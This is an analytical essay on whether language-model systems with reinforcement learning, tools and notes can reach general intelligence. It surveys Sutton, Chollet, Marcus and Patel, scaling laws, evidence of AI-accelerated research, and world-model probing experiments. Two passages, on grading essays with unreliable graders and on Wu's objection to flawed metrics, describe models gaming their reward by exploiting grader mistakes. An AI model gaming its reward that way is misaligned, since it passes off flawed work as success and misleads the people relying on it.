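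Nobody had run the linear algebra experiment when Byrnes wrote, and a success would refute his argument. His evidence is indirect. AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on training data, LLMs struggle most in unusual private codebases, and mathematicians had not seen them invent useful new conceptual frameworks. These observations predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Astra's play on ARC-AGI-3 shows that a model with frozen weights can work out unfamiliar rules and use its own notes on them. But those games rest on familiar ideas such as objects and goals, so they don't test whether a model can learn many new concepts that build on one another. A proof of an old conjecture wouldn't settle the question either, unless it needed concepts that were missing from the training data.

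If Byrnes is right, version 1 and 2 systems will not found new fields of knowledge by themselves. His argument allows for version 3 networks that update their weights, and he warns readers not to conclude from it that LLMs can't scale to superintelligence.

The commenter also argued that automating AI research may need little conceptual depth, because pretraining covers the well-developed concepts of statistics, optimisation and machine learning, and many easy improvements remain. This point matters more for forecasts than the first, because it means descent by authorship could happen even if an LLM failed the linear algebra test.

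### Notes in place of new weights

The essay *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that, in practice, notes are enough for a model to learn on the job. After each task, the model writes short memories that stay in its context window and longer documentation that it can look up. Suppose the window holds a million tokens and a task needs half of them. If the model does ten tasks a day and adds 1,000 tokens of memories after each, the other half fills up in 50 days. By then the developer may have released a better model, which inherits the notes and compresses them. If the model added only 1,000 tokens a day, the space would last 500 days.

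The essay also sketches how to train this skill with RL. A model finishes a task and writes its notes, and fresh copies of the model then use those notes on similar and unrelated tasks. The reward depends on how well they all do, minus a small penalty for the length of the notes.

This method stores information, and the essay concedes that gains in general ability would come only with the next model. To illustrate the difference, Byrnes imagines a man from 30,000 BC who is given a database of 1,000 textbooks and told to design a cheaper lidar sensor. The man can look up a laser safety rule, but he doesn't know what a laser is. LLMs, however, have trained on optics textbooks. Most of what a new employee has to learn about a company's customers, habits and software is information that good notes can hold. Byrnes's objection is much stronger for jobs whose central ideas nobody had written down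 when the model was trained.

One participant in a related discussion had long argued, like Byrnes, that learning within the context window would not be enough. They said this view had made their predictions worse, and they now leaned towards thinking that small changes, such as occasional retraining on the model's own reasoning, would be enough.

### Sutton on goals and feedback

Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that "having a goal is the essence of intelligence" and that LLMs have none. He argued that an LLM learns what a person would say in a given situation, while an agent that learns from experience predicts what will happen, sees what does happen and corrects itself. Sutton doesn't count next-token prediction as a goal, because the prediction doesn't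 influence what comes next. He also argued that without a goal no answer is right or wrong, so what an LLM learns from text can't serve as a starting point that later learning corrects.

This is a fair description of pretraining, but in reinforcement learning the model's own output determines whether the program runs or the proof passes, which supplies a goal and feedback. Patel pointed out that a model had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton replied that mathematics is different because a machine can compute the consequences of a mathematical step but has to learn the consequences of an action in the physical world.

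Sutton has since said more precisely which systems he thinks can make discoveries. In a speech reported in The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, he described discovery as variation, evaluation and selective retention. He said "ordinary" generative AI produces variations but cannot tell which are good. He credited Claude Code and DeepMind's theorem prover AlphaProof with "true creativity and true discovery", because a test suite or proof checker evaluates their output. Claude Code belongs to version 2, so his complaint about goals now applies mainly to version 1. His complaint that the weights keep nothing of what the system discovers still applies to version 2.

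Sutton also points to how animals learn. He told Patel that nobody shows a baby which muscles to move, and that squirrels learn about the world without school. Patel answered that Arctic hunters learn to catch and prepare seals by copying their elders, since nobody could reason out every step alone. Sutton accepted this but called such copying a small addition to trial and error. How animals learn doesn't determine what a machine needs, and Sutton says in Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* that he treats animal learning as an inspiration, not a requirement.

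### A world too big to learn in advance

Sutton thinks learning can never stop mainly because of the big world hypothesis, which he developed with his former student Javed. According to a summary of a talk by Javed from Amii (2023), an AI institute in Alberta, the world in many problems is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent. The agent therefore cannot represent the best policy, or rule for choosing actions, and has to approximate it.

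A made-up example shows why that might call for constant learning. Suppose an agent has room to handle only 1,000 of the world's million situations well. If situations came up at random, it could never handle more than one in a thousand. But in a new job, much the same 1,000 situations come up every week. An agent that keeps learning can replace old knowledge until it handles nearly all of them, while an agent whose 1,000 situations were picked at random and never change would handle about one.

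Sonya Huang, one of Sequoia's interviewers, objected that AI companies can generate synthetic data and that self-driving companies train largely in simulation. Javed answered that engineers had to build those simulators and repair them whenever they failed to match real roads, so human expertise remains the bottleneck. He would rather have agents learn their own simulators from experience and correct them as they go.

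*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts the big world hypothesis with the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that networks converge on a shared representation of reality as they become more capable. If the Platonic hypothesis is right, an agent trained in sufficiently varied simulations should cope with the real world without further learning. More computing power does not obviously favour either hypothesis, since it also lets an agent sense the world in more detail, which gives it more to learn.

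Even if the world is too big, an LLM need not adapt by changing its weights. It has room for far more than one job, and its context window can hold the details specific to the current one. Javed accepts that context can handle some of this adaptation, but thinks it cannot handle deeper changes. He gives the example of people who lose the sense of where their limbs are. They cannot walk at first, but over two or three years they learn to do it by watching their feet.

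One could test the argument by giving two copies of a model the same job for a year, one with frozen weights and good notes and the other with weights that update. If the frozen copy kept pace, Sutton would be wrong about that kind of job. Claude Fable 5.2's days-long projects are too short to test this. A few commercial models already change after release. Javed counts the autocomplete model in Cursor, a code editor, as continual learning because its developer updates the weights with data from many users, but he objects that an individual user cannot teach a private copy. Other start-ups are working on the same problem, including Adaption Labs and Core Automation, which a former OpenAI researcher founded, according to Fortune (2026).

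### Oak Lab

Sutton and Javed left Keen Technologies, John Carmack's AI company, in July 2026 to found Oak Lab. Their algorithms learn from one stream of experience without storing or replaying data, according to BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*.

The plan begins with catastrophic forgetting, in which training on something new overwrites what a network already knew. In the simplest case, training changes each weight by this rule:

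w_i ← w_i + α δ x_i

Here δ is the error, x_i is the input that weight i multiplies, and α is the step size, which is the same for every weight. Sutton's method, IDBD, gives each weight its own step size α_i. It raises α_i when successive corrections to that weight go in the same direction, and lowers it when they cancel out. Corrections to a weight with a noisy input raise it about as often as they lower it, so its step size shrinks and it stops fitting the noise. Sutton expects most weights in a large network to end up with tiny step sizes, which would protect what the network has already learned. The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack to build his own AI* reports that, in the lab's first research post, a version for neural networks learned the real pattern in data that was too noisy for the standard method.

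A second algorithm, continual backprop, keeps adding a few new units with random weights, because a network gradually loses the variety it started with and gets worse at learning.

The full design, Oak, would also invent its own abstractions. MIT CSAIL lists five steps, to which a household robot adds an example here:

1. The agent creates a new feature, such as "the door is open".
2. It sets itself the subproblem of making that feature true.
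3. It learns a way to solve the subproblem.
4. It learns a model of what happens when it uses that solution.
5. It plans with the model, treating "open the door" as a single step.

LeCun left open how his planner would learn to choose subgoals. Oak's candidate answer is to turn each useful feature into a subgoal. But Sutton's progress chart for Oak shows that some parts are waiting for reliable continual learning, while others have plenty of ideas but no specific proposal. Sutton also told Sequoia Capital that there were no examples of AI learning a model and then planning with it. Javed immediately narrowed the claim to models built on abstractions that the system discovers for itself. Meta's V-JEPA 2 is a counterexample to the broader claim, since it learns a model and uses it to plan the movements of robot arms.

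Oak Lab's long-term goal is an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses. Javed admits that this is impossible today, because just holding a trillion parameters in memory would probably take more than 20 watts. Sutton is counting on a hundredfold improvement in hardware within five to ten years. If efficiency doubles every 18 months, it will improve about a hundredfold in ten years but only tenfold in five.

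Oak in its pure form is version 5. But Javed does not object to pretraining, and he suggests using these algorithms to train a new foundation model from scratch so that it can keep learning after release. If that model predicted text, it would be version 3, so Oak Lab's success would not necessarily mean the end of language models.

### Chollet on skill and the acquisition of skill

Chollet created the Keras deep-learning library and the ARC-AGI benchmarks. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined the intelligence of a system as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". Leaving out some weighting terms, his formula averages the following over many tasks:

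skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Priors are what the system knew at the start, and experience is what it learned from while acquiring the skill. Generalisation difficulty measures how far the test goes beyond that experience. If one program reaches a given standard at chess after ten games and another needs ten million, they end up with the same skill, but the first is far more intelligent by this measure. Developers can produce skill with enough training data, so Chollet thinks high scores on familiar kinds of test show little about intelligence.

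Chollet proposes that a system should handle a new problem by writing a small program for it. The difficulty is that a library of 100 basic operations allows 10^20 programs of ten steps. If a neural network can narrow each step to five plausible operations, about ten million programs remain, and a computer can run those and keep any that reproduce the given examples. The system would then add useful pieces of its solutions to the library. A later problem might need only four larger pieces. With five options for each, that leaves 625 candidates. In 2025 Chollet and Mike Knoop founded a company, Ndea, to build such a system.

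Chollet's argument counts against version 1, which retrieves and recombines patterns but does not search. Version 2 is harder for him to dismiss. When OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did well on his first benchmark in December 2024, he called it a genuine breakthrough and suggested that it worked by searching over programs written in natural language. AlphaEvolve is even closer to his proposal, because it uses an LLM as the network that guides the search. If his design succeeds in that form, the resulting system will be an example of version 4 and a descendant of LLMs.

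Chollet has said that AGI will have arrived when people can no longer devise tasks that are easy for ordinary humans and hard for AI. Astra has left few such tasks in ARC-AGI-3. Whether it learned them efficiently depends on whether pretraining counts as experience. If experience means only the moves made in each game, Astra learns about as efficiently as people do. If it also includes all the tokens Astra was trained on, Astra is hugely inefficient. Chollet's formula counts prior knowledge, but people also inherit a great deal from evolution, and nobody knows how to express that inheritance in tokens.

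### Marcus on symbols

Marcus's argument is older than LLMs. In work from 1998, which he extended in his book *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), he trained a simple neural network to copy binary numbers, using only even ones, which end in 0. When given an odd number, the network still put a 0 at the end. A person who sees 1010 → 1010 and 0110 → 0110 infers the rule f(x) = x and applies it to any number.

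The network failed because the training rule changes each weight in proportion to its input. The last digit's input was always 0, so the weights leading from it never changed. The network had learned what to do with particular digits but had no variable x that could stand for any digit. Marcus concluded that minds need symbols, meaning variables and operations that work for any value of those variables, and that AI should combine neural networks with a system that has symbols.

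Transformers partly avoid this failure because they use the same weights at every position in the text, and attention can copy a token from one place to another largely regardless of which token it is. Marcus would say that they still approximate rules unreliably. For example, a network that writes out the product of two 50-digit numbers token by token may make a mistake, while ordinary software computes it exactly.

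To refute Marcus, a network would have to follow rules reliably on inputs much longer or stranger than those in its training data, without an interpreter or proof checker. Few results from 2026 can settle whether networks can do this, because the leading systems normally have such tools. When Claude Code runs a program to get an answer, Marcus can credit the programming language, and a supporter of LLMs can credit the model that wrote the program.

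Credit is easier to assign for the rules and planners that Astra wrote while playing ARC-AGI-3, because nobody gave it a symbolic description of the games. Astra's example supports Marcus's belief that symbols are useful, but it weakens his advice that researchers should design the symbolic part themselves. An LLM that can write whatever symbolic program a task needs is already a route to the hybrid system he wants.

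## The case that transformers with reinforcement learning and tools are enough

Supporters of version 2, a transformer LLM with reinforcement learning (RL) and tools, only have to show that its components are enough in combination. They argue that pretraining supplies broad knowledge, writing out its reasoning gives the network more computation for hard questions, RL trains it to use that computation well, and files and programs make up for what its frozen weights cannot store. Patel, the podcaster who interviewed Sutton, argues that the system only has to be good at AI research, because it can then help build whatever comes next.

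### What scaling laws predict

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then mostly at OpenAI, trained transformers of many sizes. They found that the pretraining loss, the average −log p penalty per token, falls along a smooth curve as developers add parameters, text or computation. The loss was roughly proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is the computation used, so ten times the computation cut the loss by about 11%.

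Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised the formula in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

L(N, D) = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A and B are constants of about 406 and 411. E, about 1.69, is the loss that would remain however large N and D became, because text is not fully predictable. Training takes about 6ND operations, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between a bigger network and more text. Kaplan's team had recommended using most of any increase in compute for a bigger network. Hoffmann's team found that network size and the amount of text should grow in about equal proportion. Their 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, outperformed a model four times its size that was trained with about as much compute but on only a fifth as much text.

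| Training computation | Parameters | Tokens of text | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.94 |
| 10 times as much | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.86 |
| 100 times | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.81 |
| 1,000 times | 2.2 trillion | 44 trillion | 1.78 |

Each tenfold increase removes about 29% of the loss above E. The lower rows extrapolate far beyond the models that Hoffmann's team trained, but such a curve is useful because a company can train a series of small models, fit the curve and estimate the loss of a large one before paying to train it.

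These small differences apply to every token, so a fall of 0.07 means the model assigns a typical 1,000-token passage about 10^31 times the probability it did before.

The formula does not show which abilities a model has at a given loss. Suppose one token in 1,000 is the decisive step in an argument, and a better model raises the probability of producing that step from 1% to 90%. The average loss falls by only 0.0045, a sixteenth of the reduction from the first tenfold increase in the table. A model could therefore gain an important skill with almost no visible change in loss, or reduce its loss noticeably by getting better at predicting names and formatting. Developers find out which has happened by testing the finished model. Larger models have so far been more capable, but the formula does not guarantee that this will continue.

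The column for text raises a different problem, because under Hoffmann's recipe the amount of training text has to grow tenfold for every hundredfold increase in computation. GPT-6 Astra's training data already included more than ten trillion tokens of text, and people will not write ten times as much to meet developers' demand.

Better text can partly replace more text. Patel and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, compared how much public datasets and network designs from 2019 to 2026 had each improved pretraining. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, reports that the data contributed more, mainly because researchers had become better at filtering text and generating synthetic text. The study is weak evidence about the leading companies' private datasets, but it suggests that running short of new human writing does not stop progress in pretraining. This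 finding does not change the shrinking return on each tenfold increase, which is one reason the case for version 1 is much weaker than the case for version 2.

### How writing out steps adds computing power

A transformer that answers immediately does a fixed amount of computation for an input of a given length, no matter how hard the question is. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal analyzed what changes when the transformer can write intermediate text before answering.

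Suppose a transformer has to track a ball under one of five cups through a long list of instructions, each of which swaps two cups. To name the ball's final position in one pass, it has to combine the whole list within its fixed number of layers. If a standard conjecture in complexity theory is true, no transformer can do this for lists of every length. But if the transformer writes down the ball's position after each swap, it only has to look up the last position it wrote and the next instruction to produce the next token, so a small network can follow the list to the end.

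Merrill and Sabharwal proved that the benefit depends on how many steps the network writes. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the network gains little. If it grows in proportion to the length, the network can follow any process with a fixed number of states, such as the cups. If it grows as a polynomial, the network can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time, the usual theoretical definition of practical computation.

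The proof concerns inputs of unlimited length, so it may be less restrictive in practice than it sounds. A 100-layer network could combine 1,000 swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and finish in ten rounds. Writing out intermediate steps matters most when each step depends on the previous one and nobody knows a shortcut, as in running an arbitrary program for 10,000 steps. The proof does not address Byrnes's doubt that text can stand in for concepts the network never learned.

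The proof also establishes only that suitable weights exist. It gives no reason to expect that training will find them.

### What reinforcement learning adds

People rarely write down every step of their thinking, so ordinary text contains few good examples of complete reasoning. RL produces them. In the simplest version, training changes the weights in proportion to

(R − b) ∇ log p(answer)

where R is the answer's score, b is the average score on that problem, and the last term is the direction that makes the answer more likely. Suppose that a model solves a problem in 10 of 100 attempts and a correct answer scores 1. Training makes the ten correct attempts more likely, with a strength of 0.9 each, and the 90 wrong ones less likely, with a strength of 0.1. Nobody marks the individual steps. Over many problems, habits that turn up more often in successful attempts, such as checking a result,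 grow stronger.

If a model attempts a problem 100 times during reinforcement learning (RL) and always fails, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing, so RL depends on pretraining. If better pretraining raises the chance of solving a problem from one in a million to one in a thousand, the average number of attempts needed for a success falls from a million to about 1,000.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that reasoning models started higher than other models on three of four measures of AI progress, and then improved two to three times as fast. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, fitted eight kinds of curve to early results on the four measures and checked which best predicted later ones. On those three measures, the best was two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest.

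One of the three measures was the time horizon developed by METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. It is the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that the time horizon has recently grown about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024, but predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, when RL will take up a sizable share of training computation. For example, if RL uses 1% of a company's computation and grows tenfold a year, it uses all of it after two years, and from then on can grow only as fast as the total.

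The three measures that accelerated mostly test programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI warns that AI progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much. The fourth, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It tests whether models can write code to classify unusual data, with five attempts and no outside tools. A computer scores WeirdML too, so its lack of acceleration doesn't show that RL fails on work that is hard to check. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused their RL on such tight conditions, and there were few early results to compare with.

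Developers can extend RL to essays, designs or business plans by having people or other models grade the answers, but this can fail if the grader is unreliable. Suppose a model produces a good answer once in 1,000 attempts, and the grader approves every good answer but also 1% of the bad ones. About ten of every eleven approved answers are then bad, and training mostly rewards the model for mistakes the grader misses. Mathematics was a favourable place to start because proof checkers make almost no errors.

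Patel replies that the skills spread. Researchers first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming, and people now use them in many other fields. But this wider use doesn't show that the models improve as quickly in those fields as they do where a computer can check their answers.

### Memory outside the weights

Written reasoning has to fit in the context window. At about 17 bits per token, a window of a million tokens holds roughly two megabytes, and a machine with a fixed amount of memory can't carry out every computation, however long it runs. A model that can read and write files as it works avoids that limit and can in principle carry out any computation an ordinary computer can. If it can also run programs, it can use them for arithmetic, which it does unreliably on its own. These tools can have a large effect on performance, as the gap between Astra's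 two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed.

Notes also have weaknesses. If an agent records that a test failed because of a network fault when the real cause was a bug, every later session starts from that mistake. A person can at least find and correct a sentence in a file, which is much harder with a belief stored in weights. Byrnes's objection that notes store facts but do not build expertise matters more. Patel agrees with much of it. He has argued for the past year and a half that current models' weak ability to learn makes them less useful at work, but he recently argued that this weakness need not hold up AI research.

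### Why a narrow model might be enough

Patel predicted in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026) that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030, and thinks it could do so as early as 2027.

Patel's argument starts with mathematics. AI could not reliably add numbers in 2023, but in 2026 it solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar reward. The philosopher Toby Ord objected that AI has shown little sign of asking powerful questions or founding new fields of mathematics. Patel answered that AI solved the Millennium Prize problem without that ability.

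He then argues that AI research suits these systems even better than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand why something is true and value a proof partly for the new ideas it brings, whereas an AI company mostly wants to know whether a change makes training cheaper or the model better, and it can find out by trying. Deep learning has needed little new theory over the past decade and a half. A machine that tried a long list of plausible ideas would help mathematics only modestly but would be extremely valuable to an AI company.

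Patel uses the transformer as an example of a discovery that could be made by connecting existing ideas. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, says people could have invented it two years earlier. Several groups already knew that attention helped networks carry information across long sequences and made training easier to run in parallel.

Patel said that AI is still worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 "can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can't be my video editor". GPT-6 and GPT-3 are both narrow by human standards, but GPT-6 does nearly everything better. He expects automated research to produce as much progress in a single year as separated those two models, and the systems at the end of that year to be general in the way people are. GPT-3 appeared in 2020 and GPT-6 in 2026, so he is predicting about six times the average pace of those years.

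The argument requires progress in AI to be measurable. Patel notes that the loss on text held back from training directly measures pretraining progress. For other kinds of system, he proposes counting the open mathematical problems they solve or timing how quickly they master an unfamiliar video game. A more exotic test would be whether a system trained only on texts written before 1700 could work out general relativity.

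Cindy Wu objected on X that defining a good metric is most of the work of making AGI, because a system that optimises a flawed metric will exploit the flaw. Held-out loss is fairly hard to exploit, provided that the test text hasn't leaked into training. But it doesn't show which abilities a model has, and it can't be used to compare an LLM with a system such as LeCun's JEPA, which doesn't predict text. A search guided by held-out loss will favour versions 1 to 3. A game-playing test is fairer to other designs, but it costs much more, because the researcher has to train a system substantially before the test is informative.

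Wu also argued that the data and training environments behind good metrics need costly human work. Patel's answer relies on his study with Han, in which the improvements to pretraining data came from work that machine-learning researchers can do without expertise in other subjects. This is reasonable for pretraining but less convincing for RL, where someone has to decide what counts as a good legal contract or video edit.

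### Evidence that AI already speeds up research

Patel opens his essay with three pieces of evidence that AI is already speeding up its own development. The most important is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, computation and staffing, and interviewed about fifteen employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

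Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models reduces the estimate to 1.4.

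According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR's staff are confident that faster growth in training computation doesn't explain the acceleration. They tentatively attribute about 80% of it to AI. If that means 80% of the extra pace, Anthropic would work at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI, compared with 2 times with it, so AI adds about two-thirds. With the lower figure of 1.4 times the old rate, AI adds about 30%.

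There is also a question about what "twice as fast" means on such a scale. Epoch AI's index of mathematical ability, for example, uses the formula

P(correct) = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the question and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Adding a fixed amount to θ multiplies the odds of a right answer by a fixed factor. On a scale of this kind, a doubled pace means that the odds multiply by that factor in half the time. Nobody knows how that translates into the number of research discoveries or the value of the finished models.

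Readers can't check the strongest evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. On the other hand, METR's team had not expected to find much acceleration (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Anthropic was also more cautious in public than METR, writing in its August report that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR used figures from the private version of that report to calculate that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

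Patel's second piece of evidence is that the heaviest 10% of AI users among OpenAI's researchers went from about $1,000 of coding-agent use a day in early summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. This fits Emberson's estimate in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, since three doublings turn $1,000 into $8,000. However, usage is an input to research, and an agent can use a great deal of computation without producing useful results.

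OpenAI reports in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the research priorities and judge the results, and OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind its measures of agent activity. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that by November, OpenAI's agents could complete 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks involving inference software, which runs finished models. This unevenness fits Patel's argument, but a project can't be finished until its hardest parts are done.

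The third piece of evidence is Anthropic's estimate that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Claude investigated how staff carried out about 15,000 tasks drawn from Anthropic's internal records, and a separate Claude model rated each kind of task on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. It rated none as fully autonomous, but more than 90% of the work involved at least collaboration between a person and AI. Because Claude rated its own contribution, the rise from February to August is stronger evidence than the level, provided that Anthropic used the same method for both months.

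### Whether faster research keeps getting faster

A twofold speed-up doesn't show that a sixfold one will follow. Suppose agents could do half the work in a research project instantly, while the other half, such as waiting for training runs to finish, took as long as before. The project would go twice as fast, and better agents wouldn't speed it up further unless they could shorten the other half. If agents instead did 90% of the work ten times faster, the project would go about five times as fast.

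Waiting for computation is the most likely obstacle. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel 2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives only a 10 to 20% chance that within three years AI will set off a long, self-reinforcing run of progress using a roughly fixed supply of computation. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts the chance above 50% and expects fully automated research to remove limitations such as LLMs' need for enormous amounts of data. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but the public can't check this finding because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

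Automated researchers could also reduce the need for large experiments by choosing them better or by testing ideas on small models first. Scaling laws help because a few small training runs can show whether a change to the network is likely to improve performance at full size. They help least with a wholly different kind of system, for which nobody has yet established a scaling law.

### Which versions the case supports

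None of this supports version 1. Scaling laws predict that a larger pretrained transformer will be better at predicting text, but at a rising price and with no guarantee about what else it will be able to do. A network that answers in one pass also has limits that more training cannot remove.

The evidence for Version 2 is strong for work that a computer can check, including much of AI research. It is moderate for other work, where Version 2 depends on skills carrying over from tasks with reliable rewards. Even without that carryover, the work a computer can check could be enough for transformative AI if research and software account for a large enough share of economic growth.

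Patel's argument supports descent by authorship, and it would still hold if version 2 failed to lead to AGI. It doesn't depend on the successor's design, but the cheapest experiments favour networks that predict tokens, so version 3 would be the most likely first product. An automated researcher could also reach LeCun's version 5, given a good test for such systems and enough computation to run it.

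Patel's video editor example gives a rough way to tell these outcomes apart. If AI becomes a good video editor within a few years through more RL and better notes, version 2 will have been sufficient. If it first needs a new way of learning on the job, Byrnes and Sutton will have been right about what was missing, even if an LLM discovered that method.

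## Experiments on what language models and video-trained models learn about the world

Several of the arguments above depend on whether a network that learns to predict a sequence also learns about what produces it. Researchers can study this by training small networks on worlds whose rules they know completely, such as a board game, a street map or a simulated solar system.

### Board games

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board and flipping their opponent's discs. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes a GPT-style network that learned only from lists of moves. The researchers trained probes, small networks that read the contents of each square from the first network's activations, and found a record of the board. A network can hold information without using it, so they also edited the activations to change the recorded board. In some situations,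 the network then chose moves that suited the altered board. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) shows that the network labels each square "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player to move, and that simple vector arithmetic on these labels controls its play.

This is a world model in the sense that it records the present state. *MetaOthello* (2026) distinguishes this kind from the predictive kind that LeCun wants.

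How well a network tracks an Othello board depends heavily on its training games. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared a network trained on championship games with one trained on synthetic games. The two did about equally well on the usual test of choosing legal moves. When the researchers forced unexpected moves on them, the championship network failed immediately, while the other kept playing almost perfectly. Tournament players avoid most strange positions, and their games are also much scarcer. The data in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) include 132,588 championship games and 23.8 million synthetic ones.

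### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa's team also trained transformers on taxi journeys across a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each example gave an origin, a destination and a list of turns. One transformer was trained on 2.9 million shortest routes and another on 91 million random walks. Both chose a legal next turn almost every time, and the one trained on shortest routes found the shortest route on 97% of unseen trips.

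But legal moves are weak evidence that a network has learned a map. Vafa's team gives the example of a Connect-4 board with 1,000 rows, on which play continues until every column is full. If a program ignores the board and picks one of the seven columns at random, more than 99% of positions still allow all its moves. A stricter test checks whether the network accepts the same continuations after two routes that end at the same intersection and have the same destination. On a scale from 0 to 1, the shortest-route network scored 0.10 and the random-walk network 0.50.

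The two networks handled detours differently. When the researchers replaced 1% of the shortest-route network's turns with random legal ones, the share of valid trips fell from 99% to 69%, and at 10% it fell to 8%. The random-walk network still completed 74% of its trips when three-quarters of its turns were random. But the map the researchers reconstructed from its routes contained streets with impossible orientations, and they concluded that the network was very far from having recovered the real map.

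Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map inside the random-walk network. For 99.6% of intersections, they could read the taxi's position from the activations with at least 90% accuracy. They also edited the activations to represent the taxi at a different intersection. For 94% of intersections, the network then chose the right move for the new position in more than half of the trials.

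The network failed because it sometimes lost track of its location. It packs the representations of about 4,500 intersections into a small part of its activations, so they overlap. Late in a long trip with the destination still far away, the signal for the true intersection weakens and the signal for another can overpower it. The network then makes a turn that would be legal somewhere else. Such situations make up 0.1% of the training data but 5.4% of the researchers' stress test. When Beckmann's team artificially strengthened the correct signal, the share of trips with an illegal turn fell from 8.5% to 2.7%.

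This defense applies only to the random-walk network. The same probes reliably identified just 12.7% of intersections in the shortest-route network, which completed no trips in the harder detour test. That network could predict a narrow set of routes well without a map, so it did not learn one. The comparison is somewhat encouraging for LLM developers, because varied data produced a map without any change to the training objective. But nobody knows how varied text would have to be for a model to learn a similar map of the world at large.

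*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) also gives some support to LeCun's case for predicting representations. It adds a second objective to next-token training, in which the network also predicts its own next internal state. In Beckmann's comparison of two networks of the same size, a probe for which street leads where was right 94.8% of the time with this objective and 81.9% without it. Success on detours rose only from 77.5% to 78.5%. The network is still a transformer that predicts tokens, so predicting representations may supplement LLMs rather than replace them.

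### Planetary orbits

Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, and Newton later explained them with a law of gravity that also applies to falling apples and tides. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a transformer that predicts orbits would also learn the law behind them. They trained it on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999).

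The researchers then trained the model a little further to predict the force on each planet, and used a program to search for the formula that best fitted its answers. The true law is F ∝ m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The search found a different wrong formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which leaves out distance. The same search found the correct law from the answers of a simple model that was given the true masses, positions and velocities, so it was possible to pass the test.

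Vafa's team also tried pairs of bodies with similar masses and gave the network two known values from each orbit, but it still produced a nonsensical law. These tests address the possible objection that nobody could infer a planet's mass from positions alone, because it has no noticeable effect on the planet's path around a much heavier sun.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (*From Kepler to Newton*, 2026) traced part of the failure to the data format. Vafa's team had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token. The tokens' representations start out random, so the network had to learn from scratch that bin 3,001 lies next to bin 3,002, and it learned this badly. Liu's team used continuous coordinates and added noise to the training inputs, and the noise stopped small errors from growing until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away.

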